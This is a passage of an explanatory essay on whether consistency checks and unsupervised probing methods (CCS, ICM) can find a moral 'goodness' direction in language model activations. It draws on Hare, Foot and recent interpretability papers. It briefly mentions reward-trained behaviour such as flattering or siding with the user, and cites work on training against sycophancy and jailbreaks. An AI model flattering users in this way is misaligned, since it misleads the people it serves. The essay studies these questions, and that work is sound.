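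Libert and colleagues used a more forgiving measure for AI agents facing rising stakes. They divided the net change in how often an agent acted by the total size of the changes from one level of stakes to the next. Rates of 90%, 60%, 30%, 10% and 40% have a net change of 50 points and a total of 110, which gives 0.45. A sequence that moves in only one direction scores 1, as does one whose reversals are small enough to be due to chance. Only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario fell below 0.9. In one of those five, GPT-5.4 recommended a plan to a confused elderly customer least often at the second-highest of five prices and more often at the highest.

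These rates are averages of 500 runs across five wordings, so they hide the large wording effects that the same study found. An agent's average response to rising stakes can be orderly even if its response to any one wording is erratic.

A direction's pointwise scores can't form a cycle, but they can fail a ladder test, for example by placing repaying a year late above repaying a month late. To count this as an error, the tester has to know which end of the ladder is better, and that is a moral label, although usually an uncontroversial one. Libert and colleagues' measure avoids the label by accepting scores that either rise steadily or fall steadily along the ladder.

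### What a direction captures when there are several rankings

A model's choices can alternate between rankings because the prompts differ or because its reasoning varies. A direction gives each case a fixed score when the case is read alone, so its scores must match one of those rankings or some blend of them.

Suppose a model sometimes ranks replies to a friend's bad concert by honesty and sometimes by kindness (the scores are invented):

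| Reply | Honesty | Kindness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the whole truth | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Soften the truth | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Lie | 0 | 10 | 5 |

A direction that captured honesty would match every choice the model makes by honesty but none that it makes by kindness. The average of the two puts softening the truth first. That may be a sensible compromise, but the model doesn't rank it first by either honesty or kindness.

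Ordinary ways of fitting a direction tend to produce such averages. If a tester uses least squares to fit w to scores averaged over several rankings, the result is exactly the weighted average of the directions that would fit each ranking separately. In the car example, if first place earns 2 points, second 1 and last 0, each person totals 3 points. A direction fitted to those totals would give all three people the same score, although none of the rankings has a tie.

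When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over severity levels and orders, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Wasson and colleagues call this an artifact of averaging. Part of the improvement may be real, because averaging over orders removes the tendency to pick a particular position, but they also averaged over severity levels, so we can't tell how much.

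A direction can follow different rankings if something in the prompt determines which one applies. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to do. They fitted a utility to each task and trained a linear probe to predict that utility from the activations for that task alone. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

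The researchers then told the model to play other characters. An evil character's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the default assistant's, so a probe that had captured only the assistant's ranking should have had about the same correlation with the evil character's utilities. The actual correlation was 0.24. The direction had partly followed the change of character, although 0.24 is low and probes generally remained biased towards the character whose choices they were trained on. A probe trained on Qwen's default choices predicted almost nothing about a version of Qwen fine-tuned to be sadistic.

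The probe scored harmless replies above harmful ones when Gemma played the assistant, and reversed that order when Gemma played the evil character. A direction that measures preferences should change with the character in this way. But someone playing a villain can still know that the villain's acts are wrong, so a candidate goodness direction should give harmful acts low scores whichever character the model plays, even if this makes its scores agree less with the model's choices.

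High agreement with the model's choices doesn't identify a unique direction either. Gilg and colleagues found several directions at right angles to one another that all predicted its preferences on the kinds of task used for training.

A tester can find out what a direction has captured by measuring how often its scores agree with the model's choices, separately for each character, prompt and order. High agreement in one condition and low agreement in the others suggests that the direction follows one ranking, while middling agreement everywhere suggests an average. The test needs pairs on which the rankings disagree. Almost any moral ranking puts comforting a crying child above mocking one, so a direction could match thousands of choices like that and the tester still wouldn't know which ranking it follows.

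## Which other directions would pass all three checks

A direction passes all three checks if it gives every wording of a case the same score, ignores who plays which part and never produces a cycle. Such a direction might measure goodness, or it might measure something else that has the same three properties. How strongly a pass suggests goodness depends on how many alternatives there are and how plausible each one is.

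### Six cases and 720 rankings

Take six cases:

- A borrower repays a loan on the day she promised.
- A borrower repays a month late.
- A borrower has the money but never repays.
- A driver stops to help an injured cyclist.
- A driver goes past an injured cyclist.
- A driver runs over a cyclist on purpose.

A tester writes 100 versions of each case with different wordings and names, then sorts the 600 texts into six equivalence classes. Two texts belong to the same class if they describe the same facts, or would if the names were rearranged.

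Any scoring that gives all the texts in a class the same number passes all three checks, whatever numbers are chosen. It passes the supervenience check because two wordings of a case are in the same class, and the universalizability check because two versions with the people swapped are also in the same class. It passes the transitivity check because numerical order is transitive.

The supervenience and universalizability checks require a scoring to give each class a single number, and any scoring that does so passes all three checks, whichever number goes to which class. There are 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 ways to rank six classes without ties, and all of them pass, including rankings that put running over a cyclist at the top and repaying on time at the bottom.

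The checks still eliminate many possibilities. Without them, there would be about 10¹⁴⁰⁸ ways to rank the 600 texts. If the tester uses pairwise choices instead of scores, the six cases form 15 pairs and allow 32,768 sets of answers, of which only 720 contain no cycle. But the checks eliminate rankings only for inconsistency, and the remaining 720 include every strict order of the six cases.

If a direction w passes, so does −w, which reverses every ranking and leaves the size of every gap unchanged. The checks therefore can't distinguish a goodness direction from a badness direction. A single moral label, such as "stopping to help the cyclist is better than running him over", is enough to choose between those two, but it eliminates only half of the 720 rankings. The checks don't eliminate any of them, so finding the right one takes at least ten such comparisons, because nine yes-or-no answers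 can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

A scoring that gives all 600 texts a 7 also passes. The ratio R, which divides the spread within classes by the spread between them, is then 0/0. A tester can exclude constant scores by fixing the length of w and requiring some minimum spread between the class averages. But an irrelevant direction, such as one for whether the story involves a cyclist, could still meet that minimum by scoring three of the classes 1 and the other three 0.

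### From scores to directions

A direction can't assign scores this freely, because each score must equal w·h(x). But this restriction hardly matters in a small test.

Requiring equal scores for two texts x and y puts one linear equation on w:

w·(h(x) − h(y)) = 0

If a model represents each text with 4,096 numbers, w has 4,096 entries. Each equation that doesn't follow from the others removes one dimension from the space of possible directions, so 1,000 pairs that give such equations leave 3,096 dimensions.

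A direction is easy to move into the space that remains. Suppose a model represents each text with only three numbers, and the formal version of a story differs from the plain version by d = (1, 0, 2). The direction w = (3, 0, 0) scores the formal version 3 points higher. Dividing w·d by d·d gives 0.6, and subtracting 0.6 × d from w gives (2.4, 0, −1.2). This new direction scores both versions the same, because 2.4 × 1 − 1.2 × 2 = 0.

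The same kind of projection works for 1,000 pairs at once. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would keep about 76% of its squared length, so the projected direction would have a cosine of about 0.87 with the original. It would be almost as arbitrary as before, yet it would pass perfectly on all 1,000 pairs.

If the activations of the 600 texts are linearly independent, a tester can choose any of the 720 rankings and find directions that produce it exactly. Fixing the scores of all 600 texts takes 600 equations, and 4,096 unknowns are more than enough to solve them.

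Only pairs that played no part in finding or adjusting w can test it, and they should involve new cases and new kinds of rewording. If formal and slangy texts always differ along the same few dimensions, a direction adjusted on some of these pairs will also pass on the rest, though it may still fail on translations. Passing on new pairs shows that a direction ignores wording, but many directions unrelated to ethics could do the same.

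### Are the prominent directions few?

One could reply that most of those 3,096 dimensions contain no plausible candidate for a goodness direction, because researchers look for directions along which a model's activations vary strongly and systematically. If only a few such directions pass the checks, someone could list them and pick out the right one.

Collin Burns made this reply about truth in 2022, according to *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). In that paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that a method of finding truth by consistency is compatible with arbitrary features. Burns's idea was that few of those features would be truth-like. Farquhar and colleagues disagree because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different people believe, and they mention political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people.

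One of their experiments shows how such a belief can become the most prominent feature. They gave Chinchilla, a model from 2022, film reviews and added a remark that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The prompt also said that Alice was an expert and that everyone copied her answers. Methods that search for a truth-like feature without labels then found Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. The probes may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, but that is also not the reviewer's opinion.

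The problem is probably worse in ethics. It is useful for a model to represent what Catholics, libertarians or Victorian judges would call wrong, and any reasonably consistent set of moral views gives another ranking that passes all three checks.

The reply requires a method of listing prominent directions that includes the goodness direction, and nobody knows whether goodness is prominent. The list would also have to be short. With 50 candidates, six verdicts could identify the right one if each eliminated half of those left. But the verdicts would have to concern cases on which the candidates differ. Goodness and social approval differ mainly where most people are mistaken, so a survey of human opinion can't supply the verdicts needed to distinguish them.

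### Six rival features

Some rivals are much easier to eliminate than others. The table leaves out transitivity, which every direction passes.

| Feature | Does it survive rewording? | Does it survive swapping the people? | Where it can differ from goodness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text length | No | Yes, if the names are equally long | A long account of a murder |
| Positive tone | Only if every version has the same tone | Yes | A cheerful account of a fraud |
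| Legality | Yes | Yes | Breaking a promise to visit a dying friend |
| Social approval | Mostly | Mostly | A popular persecution |
| Welfare | Yes | Yes | Killing one patient to save five |
| What the developer rewards | It depends on the rewards | It depends on the rewards | Flattering the user |

A direction for *text length* fails as soon as the tester compares a short version of a case with a long one.

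A direction for *positive tone* could pass if the tester wrote every version in the neutral style of a police report. The tester can rule it out by varying the tone, since it would score "The company let 300 people go" and "The company threw 300 people out of work" differently, though they report much the same event. Varying the tone still wouldn't rule out a direction for how pleasant the events themselves are, which would score a wedding above a funeral in any style, though neither is morally better.

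*Legality* would pass because the law applies to facts and, at least in principle, treats everyone alike. The story has to make clear which country's law applies. Otherwise a rewording could change the model's guess about the country and make the direction fail.

Whether *social approval* would pass depends on what the direction tracks. Real people respond to wording, and they forgive a singer they love for things they would condemn in a stranger. A direction that copied these reactions would fail some pairs. But a model could instead represent what most people would think of an act if they knew the facts, and a direction that tracked this would pass nearly every test. Widespread prejudice wouldn't make it fail, because caste and sex are general features that stay with the roles when the tester swaps names.

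*Welfare*, meaning how well everyone's life goes in total, passes both checks easily. Whether it is a rival to goodness is a moral question, since utilitarians think an act is right when it produces the most welfare. Someone who uses the case of the five patients to show that a direction measures "only" welfare has already rejected the simplest form of utilitarianism.

*What the developer rewards* in training could be almost anything. If the people or models that rate the answers prefer polite, confident prose, a direction for reward fails when the tester changes the style. If they prefer answers that side with the user, it fails when "Ana kept the money" becomes "I kept the money". A direction that followed a written policy about which acts to condemn would pass, unless the policy treated leaking the developer's documents as worse than leaking those of an otherwise identical company. In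 that case, it would fail when the tester swapped the companies' names.

A real direction may measure a mixture of these features. Cho and colleagues, for example, found that their grammar direction followed morality more closely than grammar. The equations for w allow every mixture of directions that pass. If w and v each give two texts equal scores, so does 0.6w + 0.4v. A direction that was mostly goodness with a large share of legality would therefore pass exactly, provided both of its parts did.

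### The fanatic

R. M. Hare faced a similar problem with people. Worthy (1971), in *Understanding Moral Judgment*, gives the example of someone who says that all people with brown eyes should be shot. If the speaker turns out to have brown eyes, he must either withdraw the principle or accept that he should be shot too. Hare expected nearly everyone to withdraw it. He used the word *fanatic* for someone who keeps the principle because an ideal matters more to him than anyone's interests, including his own.

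Hare's main example of a fanatic was a Nazi. Shown proof that he and his family are Jewish, a consistent Nazi would have to agree that they should all go to the death camps. If he agrees, his principle is universal and he applies it without exception. *Fanático moral* (Carvalho de Oliveira, 2021) explains that Hare called such fanatics "pure" and distinguished them from "impure" ones, who reason badly, have their facts wrong or can't imagine being the victim. Better reasoning or information could in principle change an impure fanatic's mind, but a pure fanatic has made none of these mistakes.

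In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare answered that pure fanatics are possible but very rare. They become dangerous mainly when they win over ordinary people by hiding facts or stirring up emotions that cloud the imagination. He thought that if people understood how moral argument works, few would follow them.

This is a reasonable answer about people, most of whom don't want to die for an ideal. It doesn't help someone testing a direction, because a direction has no interests to set against its scores. A direction that gave high scores to shooting people with brown eyes would keep those scores under any rewording. Swapping names wouldn't change them either, because eye colour stays with the role. There is also little reason to assume that a model has no such direction, since models learn to predict text by and about fanatics.

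In *Moral Thinking*, Hare tried to close the gap. He argued that I can't fully know how much someone else is suffering unless I form an equally strong preference not to suffer like that if I were in their place. A fanatic who knows what he is doing to his victims thus acquires preferences as strong as theirs, and these usually outweigh his preference for his ideal. If his preference for the ideal is strong enough to outweigh everyone else's preferences, Hare's utilitarianism supports him, though Hare thought such a case very unlikely.

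The encyclopedia entry *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)* asks whether Hare derived utilitarianism from his analysis of moral language or assumed it to save that analysis. A fanatic might insist that his victims' preferences deserve no weight, and that his own would deserve none if he were one of them. Rejecting his position requires holding that everyone's preferences count equally, and a check that required equal weight would be testing for a moral view.

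### Foot's hedgehogs

Philippa Foot thought that Hare's formal conditions were too weak even to identify a moral opinion, let alone a correct one. In *Moral Arguments* (1958), she imagines people who forbid one another to run left-handed round a tree or to watch hedgehogs by moonlight. They obey these rules and apply them to everyone, but admit that the rules are completely pointless. If form were all that mattered, such a rule could be a basic moral principle, which Foot found very hard to accept.

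Foot's argument starts from the word "rude". Calling behaviour rude expresses disapproval, but it also implies that the behaviour causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Someone who calls it rude to walk slowly up to a front door, but doesn't think this offends anyone, is using the word without actually thinking the behaviour is rude. Foot argued that moral words have similar limits. To think something is a duty, a person must be able to say why it matters, and the answer has to involve harm, benefit or something else important to people.

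The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) describes a later example in which someone regards it as a duty to clasp his hands three times in an hour and praises others for doing so. Foot holds that his attitude and universal rule don't make this a moral judgment unless some special background connects the clasping with human good or harm.

Hare (1963) replied that people who build a particular content into moral words are trying to make "verbal legislation do the work of moral thought". If "wrong" meant "harmful", we could settle some moral disagreements by consulting a dictionary. According to Worthy, Hare also thought that what Foot considered a conceptual absurdity was only very odd. In his view, it is logically possible to want anything, and people's moral views are similar because their wants happen to be similar. If a word such as "rude" has an evaluation built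 into it, we can describe the same behaviour in neutral terms and decide for ourselves how to evaluate it.

Hare also wanted people from different cultures and generations to be able to disagree about morality without talking past each other. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism* explains that he therefore distinguished the meaning of "good", which they could share, from their criteria for applying it, which could differ.

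Foot had anticipated the charge of legislating, and replied that it begs the question by assuming that the hedgehog rules are moral rules. If her criteria excluded a real moralist, that would only show that their wording was wrong. She tested them on Nietzsche, who said he wanted to increase suffering. She counted him as a moralist because he defended this by appealing to strength and individuality.

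Foot is more convincing about hedgehogs than Hare is, but the example of Nietzsche shows how little her condition excludes. It may exclude the man who wants to shoot people with brown eyes and offers no reason, but it doesn't exclude a Nazi who says that persecution will make the nation strong, because he too is appealing to a supposed benefit.

A tester can turn Foot's point into a further check by varying how much harm an act does and seeing whether the score changes. Directions for hedgehogs, cyclists and text length would fail. Directions for welfare and social approval would pass, and so probably would one for legality, because both people and laws usually treat greater harm as worse. The tester doesn't need to settle whether Hare or Foot was right about the word "moral", because a direction that tracked the hedgehog rules wouldn't be a goodness direction on either view. Hare would say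 it represented an absurd morality, and Foot would say it represented no morality at all.

### How far a pass should change the tester's mind

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before running the checks a tester thinks a candidate direction has a 20% chance of measuring goodness, a 30% chance of measuring social approval and a 50% chance of measuring some surface feature such as length. A real goodness direction would pass 90% of the time, failing only because of noise. An approval direction would pass 85% of the time, and a surface feature 2%. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance of passing, then divides by the sum of these products, 0.445.

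| What the direction measures | Before the checks | Chance of passing | Product | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness | 20% | 90% | 0.180 | 40.4% |
| Social approval | 30% | 85% | 0.255 | 57.3% |
| A surface feature | 50% | 2% | 0.010 | 2.2% |

The probability of goodness has doubled, but almost all of the gain comes from eliminating the surface feature, and the probability of approval has risen nearly as much. If the tester had already excluded surface features and started with 40% for goodness and 60% for approval, a pass would have raised the probability of goodness only to 41.4%.

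A failure would have been much more informative about goodness. Its probability would have fallen from 20% to 3.6%.

More checks of the same kind help very little. Each pass multiplies the odds that the direction represents goodness rather than approval by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. Raising the probability of goodness to 90% would take 46 independent passes. Repeated paraphrase tests on one direction are far from independent, because an approval direction that passes one will probably pass the next.

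A single case on which goodness and approval disagree can provide far more evidence than another pass. Suppose a goodness direction has a 90% chance of scoring such a case correctly, an approval direction 20% and a surface feature 50%. A correct score would raise the probability that the tested direction is a goodness direction from 40% to 74%. It would also provide as much evidence against approval as about 26 further passes.

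But someone has to know the correct score. Hiding a runaway slave in 1850 was illegal and many people condemned it, so the case can separate goodness from legality or from approval in 1850. It can't separate goodness from approval today, because most people now approve of it. For that, the tester needs a case that most people today misjudge, and has to trust a minority verdict on it.

### The moral judgment inside the equivalence classes

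Another way to make the checks eliminate more rivals is to enlarge the equivalence classes. Suppose one driver leaves an injured cyclist behind, another runs a cyclist over, and both cyclists die. A tester who sees no moral difference between killing and letting die could put the two cases in the same class. That would reduce the number of classes from six to five, and the number of rankings that pass from 720 to 120.

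Every direction passes the test if the tester puts each text in its own class. Putting all the texts in one class leaves only constant scores, which the spread condition excludes. Between these extremes, the test's strength depends on which differences the tester chooses to ignore. Each choice implies that some cases are equally good, which is a moral label even though it doesn't call either case better.

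| Difference that the tester ignores | A direction that can fail as a result | Who might object |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and names | Text length | Almost nobody |
| Whether the borrower is a man or a woman | Approval in a sexist society | People with different standards for men and women |
| Whether a doctor kills a patient or lets the patient die | Legality | Most people who reject consequentialism |
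| Whether the animal in pain is a dog or a pig | Social approval today | Many people who eat pork |

The last row would separate goodness from what people now approve of, which the Bayesian example showed was needed. But it works only if a dog's pain and a pig's equal pain matter equally. If they don't, the tester would eliminate a direction for correctly treating them differently.

Hare's theory doesn't specify which differences to ignore, other than the bare difference between one individual and another. As Worthy explains, Hare thought that a feature is morally relevant for a speaker if the speaker is willing to apply it universally, so eye colour becomes relevant for anyone prepared to be shot for having brown eyes. Worthy objects that we don't describe features neutrally. For example, calling someone mentally ill may already involve a view about how people ought to behave. A tester who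 decides whether to ignore mental illness may be relying on that view without noticing.

A tester who is sure that eye colour never matters can put brown-eyed and blue-eyed victims in the same class, and the direction that favours shooting brown-eyed people will then fail. But this doesn't rule out every fanatical direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an ideal on which debtors deserve a hard time. Whether someone owes money often does matter morally, so no sensible tester would put debtors and everyone else in the same class, and a direction that followed this ideal would still pass.

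## Using consistency to find a moral direction rather than to check one

Someone with no moral labels could search a model's activations for a direction that satisfies the consistency rules, instead of checking a direction they already have. Passing the checks would then no longer be evidence that the direction represents goodness, because the search discards any direction that fails, whereas a direction found another way could have failed. The result depends on which consistent feature the search can find most easily.

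Suppose a tester looks for the direction with the smallest R, the spread of scores within cases divided by the spread between cases. A direction for whether a story involves a cyclist might give the three loan cases a score of 0 and the three cyclist cases a score of 1, with differences in wording producing a spread of 0.05 within each case. Its R is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, half that of the invented goodness direction in the loan example, so the tester would choose it over the goodness direction.

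### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of search to truth in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question q into a *contrast pair*. For "Are cats mammals?", one text, x⁺, adds the answer "Yes" and the other, x⁻, adds "No", so exactly one of them is true. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove that difference, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts.

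They then train a linear probe p, which estimates the probability that a text is true, to minimise the sum of two losses:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving both answers 0.5 every time, so the confidence loss pushes one of the two probabilities towards 0. For the question "Was it wrong of Ana to keep the money?", if the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04. If it gives both 0.5, the losses are 0 and 0.25.

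CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, all tiny by present standards, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. When Burns and colleagues filled the prompt with wrong answers, the accuracy of one of the models, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy on that model didn't fall. This suggests that a probe might pick up a moral judgment that a model represents but doesn't express.

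The method can't tell true from false by itself. Swapping p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) in every pair leaves both losses the same, so a probe that calls every truth false does equally well. Burns and colleagues reported whichever of the two readings was more accurate, which requires correct answers. They also suggested using conjunctions, and *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, 2023) used conjunctive logic to remove the need for labels. Conjunctions help because "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, whereas a probe with the labels reversed would call it true whenever it called either part true.

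The same trick could fix the sign of a probe for the truth of moral statements. It helps less with a goodness direction, which scores situations. If the goodness of two separate events adds up, that rule still holds when every sign is reversed, so we can't use it to tell which end of the direction is good.

### Any yes-or-no feature will do

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS losses don't single out truth. Let t(q) be any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether q mentions a cyclist, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = t(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − t(q). Then

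consistency loss = [t(q) − (1 − (1 − t(q)))]² = [t(q) − t(q)]² = 0

confidence loss = min{t(q), 1 − t(q)}² = 0

The confidence loss is zero because either t(q) or 1 − t(q) is 0. Neither loss can be negative, so this probe is optimal, and its answer to every question is t(q). It would answer yes to both "Was it wrong to help the cyclist?" and "Was it right to help the cyclist?" The theorem is the counterpart, for yes-or-no questions, of the fact that 720 rankings pass the three checks.

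A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Reversing a probe's answers on any set of questions leaves its total loss unchanged, provided that the confidence loss treats probabilities near 1 like those near 0. Any probe can therefore become a probe for anything else without changing its loss.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems show only that such probes exist, not that training will find them, or even that a linear probe can compute them from a model's activations. The probe that training finds depends on the prompt, the model and the training method, and nobody has a good reason to expect those to favour truth.

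In their experiments, they added "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS and two other unsupervised methods had classified the reviews well without the added word, but with it their accuracy fell to chance (50%). The other two methods mostly detected the random word instead. CCS also did so from many of its 50 random starting points, sometimes with 100% accuracy.

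In the experiment with Alice, her opinion of each review replaced the random word, as a more realistic addition to the text. A subtler version left out her answer for the new text and only showed her naming the topics of earlier ones. She named them correctly, except for texts about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give for new texts about companies, although they differed from the other probes only in their starting values. The two other methods mostly still gave the right topic.

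These results vary between models. The random words affected an instruction-trained model less, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes tracked it. But CCS agreed with one of the other methods, which ignores consistency, more often than their accuracies would predict, which suggests that the consistency loss contributed little to what CCS found.

Adding more rules might remove distractions such as "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt it would remove the opinions of people the model can simulate, because those opinions can satisfy the new rules too.

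### Searching for rankings and for harm

A goodness direction has to rank cases, which CCS doesn't do. Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, adapted it to rank things such as countries by size and product reviews by stance. In one version, the model reads each item separately and the probe gives it a score s. The loss for two items A and B is

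min{max(0, s(A) − s(B) + m), max(0, s(B) − s(A) + m)}

This loss is zero whenever the scores differ by at least the margin m, whichever is higher. With a margin of 2, scores of 12, 6 and 3 for repaying on time, late and never have zero loss, but so do scores of 3, 12 and 6. Stoehr and colleagues also designed a loss for whole lists, because pairwise comparisons can form cycles. Scoring each item separately can't produce a cycle, so transitivity doesn't help in choosing between rankings.

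The probes nevertheless did better than prompting on two small models and at least as well on a larger one. Much of this is probably because each prompt named the criterion, as in "The size of Canada is", so the activations probably varied mainly with size. Someone looking for goodness could write "The moral goodness of this act is", but would then find whatever the model associates with those words. The evaluation also counted a completely reversed ranking as correct.

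In reply to Farquhar and colleagues, Stoehr and colleagues say that they mainly want accurate rankings and that they test their probes on tasks not used in training. This is a fair defence when the probes rank countries by size, because anyone can look up the correct order.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, came closer to ethics by applying CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements. One pair is "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Each statement gets a "Yes" and a "No", which makes four texts. The researchers' *contradiction index* is high when a probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

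CI = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

They illustrate it with simulated values for a model that believes the safe statement and one that believes the harmful statement:

| Statement believed | Safe, Yes | Safe, No | Harmful, Yes | Harmful, No | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Harmful | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Both models get a low index because both are consistent. Swapping the values of the safe and harmful statements would change neither the index nor the paper's other new measure, which compares accepting one statement with rejecting the other. Only a third measure, accuracy, depends on which statement is safe, so it requires labeled pairs.

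The experiments covered 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In the larger ones, replacing "not" with the meaningless "ttt" changed the two consistency measures by about 0.3 on average, while constructing the pairs differently changed the measures by less than 0.1. The probes were therefore sensitive to negation and not just to an extra word. But in the paper's examples the harmful statement is usually also the false one, so a truth direction could separate the statements as well as a moral direction could.

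### Labels that predict one another

The strongest results come from a method that adds a second ingredient to consistency. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), which searches for a set of labels instead of a direction. A set scores well if the model can predict each label from all the others and if few labels contradict each other:

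score = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − number of contradictions

Here yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is called *mutual predictability*. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares it to a shortcut that statisticians use when the probability of a whole set of values would take too much computation to find.

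The search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. If the new set of labels scores higher, the search keeps it. Otherwise it usually goes back to the old set, and it becomes more likely to do so as the search continues.

Wen and colleagues give an example with two pairs of claims. The first pair is the claim that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the reverse claim. The second is the claim that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests for it, and the reverse claim. Four sets of labels are logically consistent, because exactly one claim in each pair is true. Mutual predictability favours the set that labels honesty and correct code as more harmless, since this fits what the model has learned about the word "harmless". That also fixes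 the sign, which CCS couldn't do.

On three benchmarks, ICM did far better than CCS and about as well as training on labels (accuracy in %):

| Task | CCS | Training on ICM's labels | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

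ICM also beat people at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, scoring about 80% compared with 60% for human annotators. So the method can bring out an ability that exceeds its users' own. But the researchers knew this only because the bloggers had stated their gender, and nothing similar exists for moral questions.

The consistency rules play a small part in this success. Without them, performance on misconceptions fell only moderately, but on the choice between replies the search almost always collapsed into giving every example the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability matters most and that the rules mainly prevent such collapses.

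Later work makes the benchmarks look easier. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, took a model's first answers, removed the contradictions and trained the model on the result. On two of the three benchmarks, this nearly matched training on correct labels. They also had trouble reproducing ICM. In one run, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

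The benchmark on misconceptions also leaked information about the correct labels. Its consistency rule required answers with the same correct label to get the same predicted label. If the model identified one answer as false, the rule made it reject others that it could not classify confidently. A search for a moral direction would have the same leak if someone wrote their own judgments about which cases were equally good into the rules.

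### Whose morality the search recovers

Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to moral judgments. They used four open-weight models and 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments on claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". ICM used no human labels for training, but its labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time with every model. Answers from the chatbot versions of the same models matched less often, even with human-labeled examples in the prompt.

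On ETHICS, agreement on commonsense morality rose from 65% to 86% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 67% to 96% in Mistral-7B. On the utilitarian part, where the task is to pick the more pleasant of two experiences, agreement reached only 60% in both models. The two benchmarks aren't fully independent, because Norm Bank includes items from the commonsense part of ETHICS.

This is good evidence that models learn a great deal about human moral judgment before anyone trains them to behave well, but much weaker evidence that a search can find moral truth. Norm Bank was released as a record of people's moral opinions rather than as a standard of what is right, so a method that recovered common opinion perfectly would score 100%.

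The models may also have seen the test material. Both benchmarks draw on public sources, and ETHICS came out years before these models. Wen and colleagues say they can't check this for Llama because its training text isn't available. They argue that contamination can't explain everything, since ICM also worked on private data used to train Claude.

ICM can also find only concepts that are already *salient*, or prominent in the model's understanding of the task. Wen and colleagues showed this by asking for the better of two poems when "better" secretly meant mentioning the sun. ICM did no better than chance. A moral insight that few people have written about could be just as hard to find. The model might represent it as one unusual opinion among many, and labels that follow the prevailing view would be easier to predict from one another.

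In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when another feature is more salient than the intended one. They used political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. Most methods did well when the prompt asked about leaning but badly when it asked about accuracy, because they found the leaning in both cases. The methods included CCS but not ICM. In place of ICM, the paper tested a related method that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own answers back to it as examples.

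That relative of ICM also produced the result most relevant to ethics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by the researchers, describes how they mixed maths solutions with political value claims, hoping the claims would get intermediate scores. Instead, the method marked every typically liberal answer as correct. Some of those answers may be right, but the method had no evidence for that beyond what the model had learned from text.

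A few labels might steer the search away from such features. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on the CCS losses together with correct labels for the easy task of comparing numbers, which helped only sometimes. In ethics, the easy labels could come from cases like comforting or mocking a crying child, but approval and goodness agree on those cases, so the labels wouldn't distinguish between them.

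### Training the model to be consistent

Instead of searching for a consistent direction, a developer can make the model itself more consistent. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, pair a clean prompt with a wrapped one, which adds something that shouldn't matter, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer. One of their methods trains the model to answer the wrapped prompt as it had answered the clean one. Another works on activations. If h₀ stands for the activations before training, it minimises the average of

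‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

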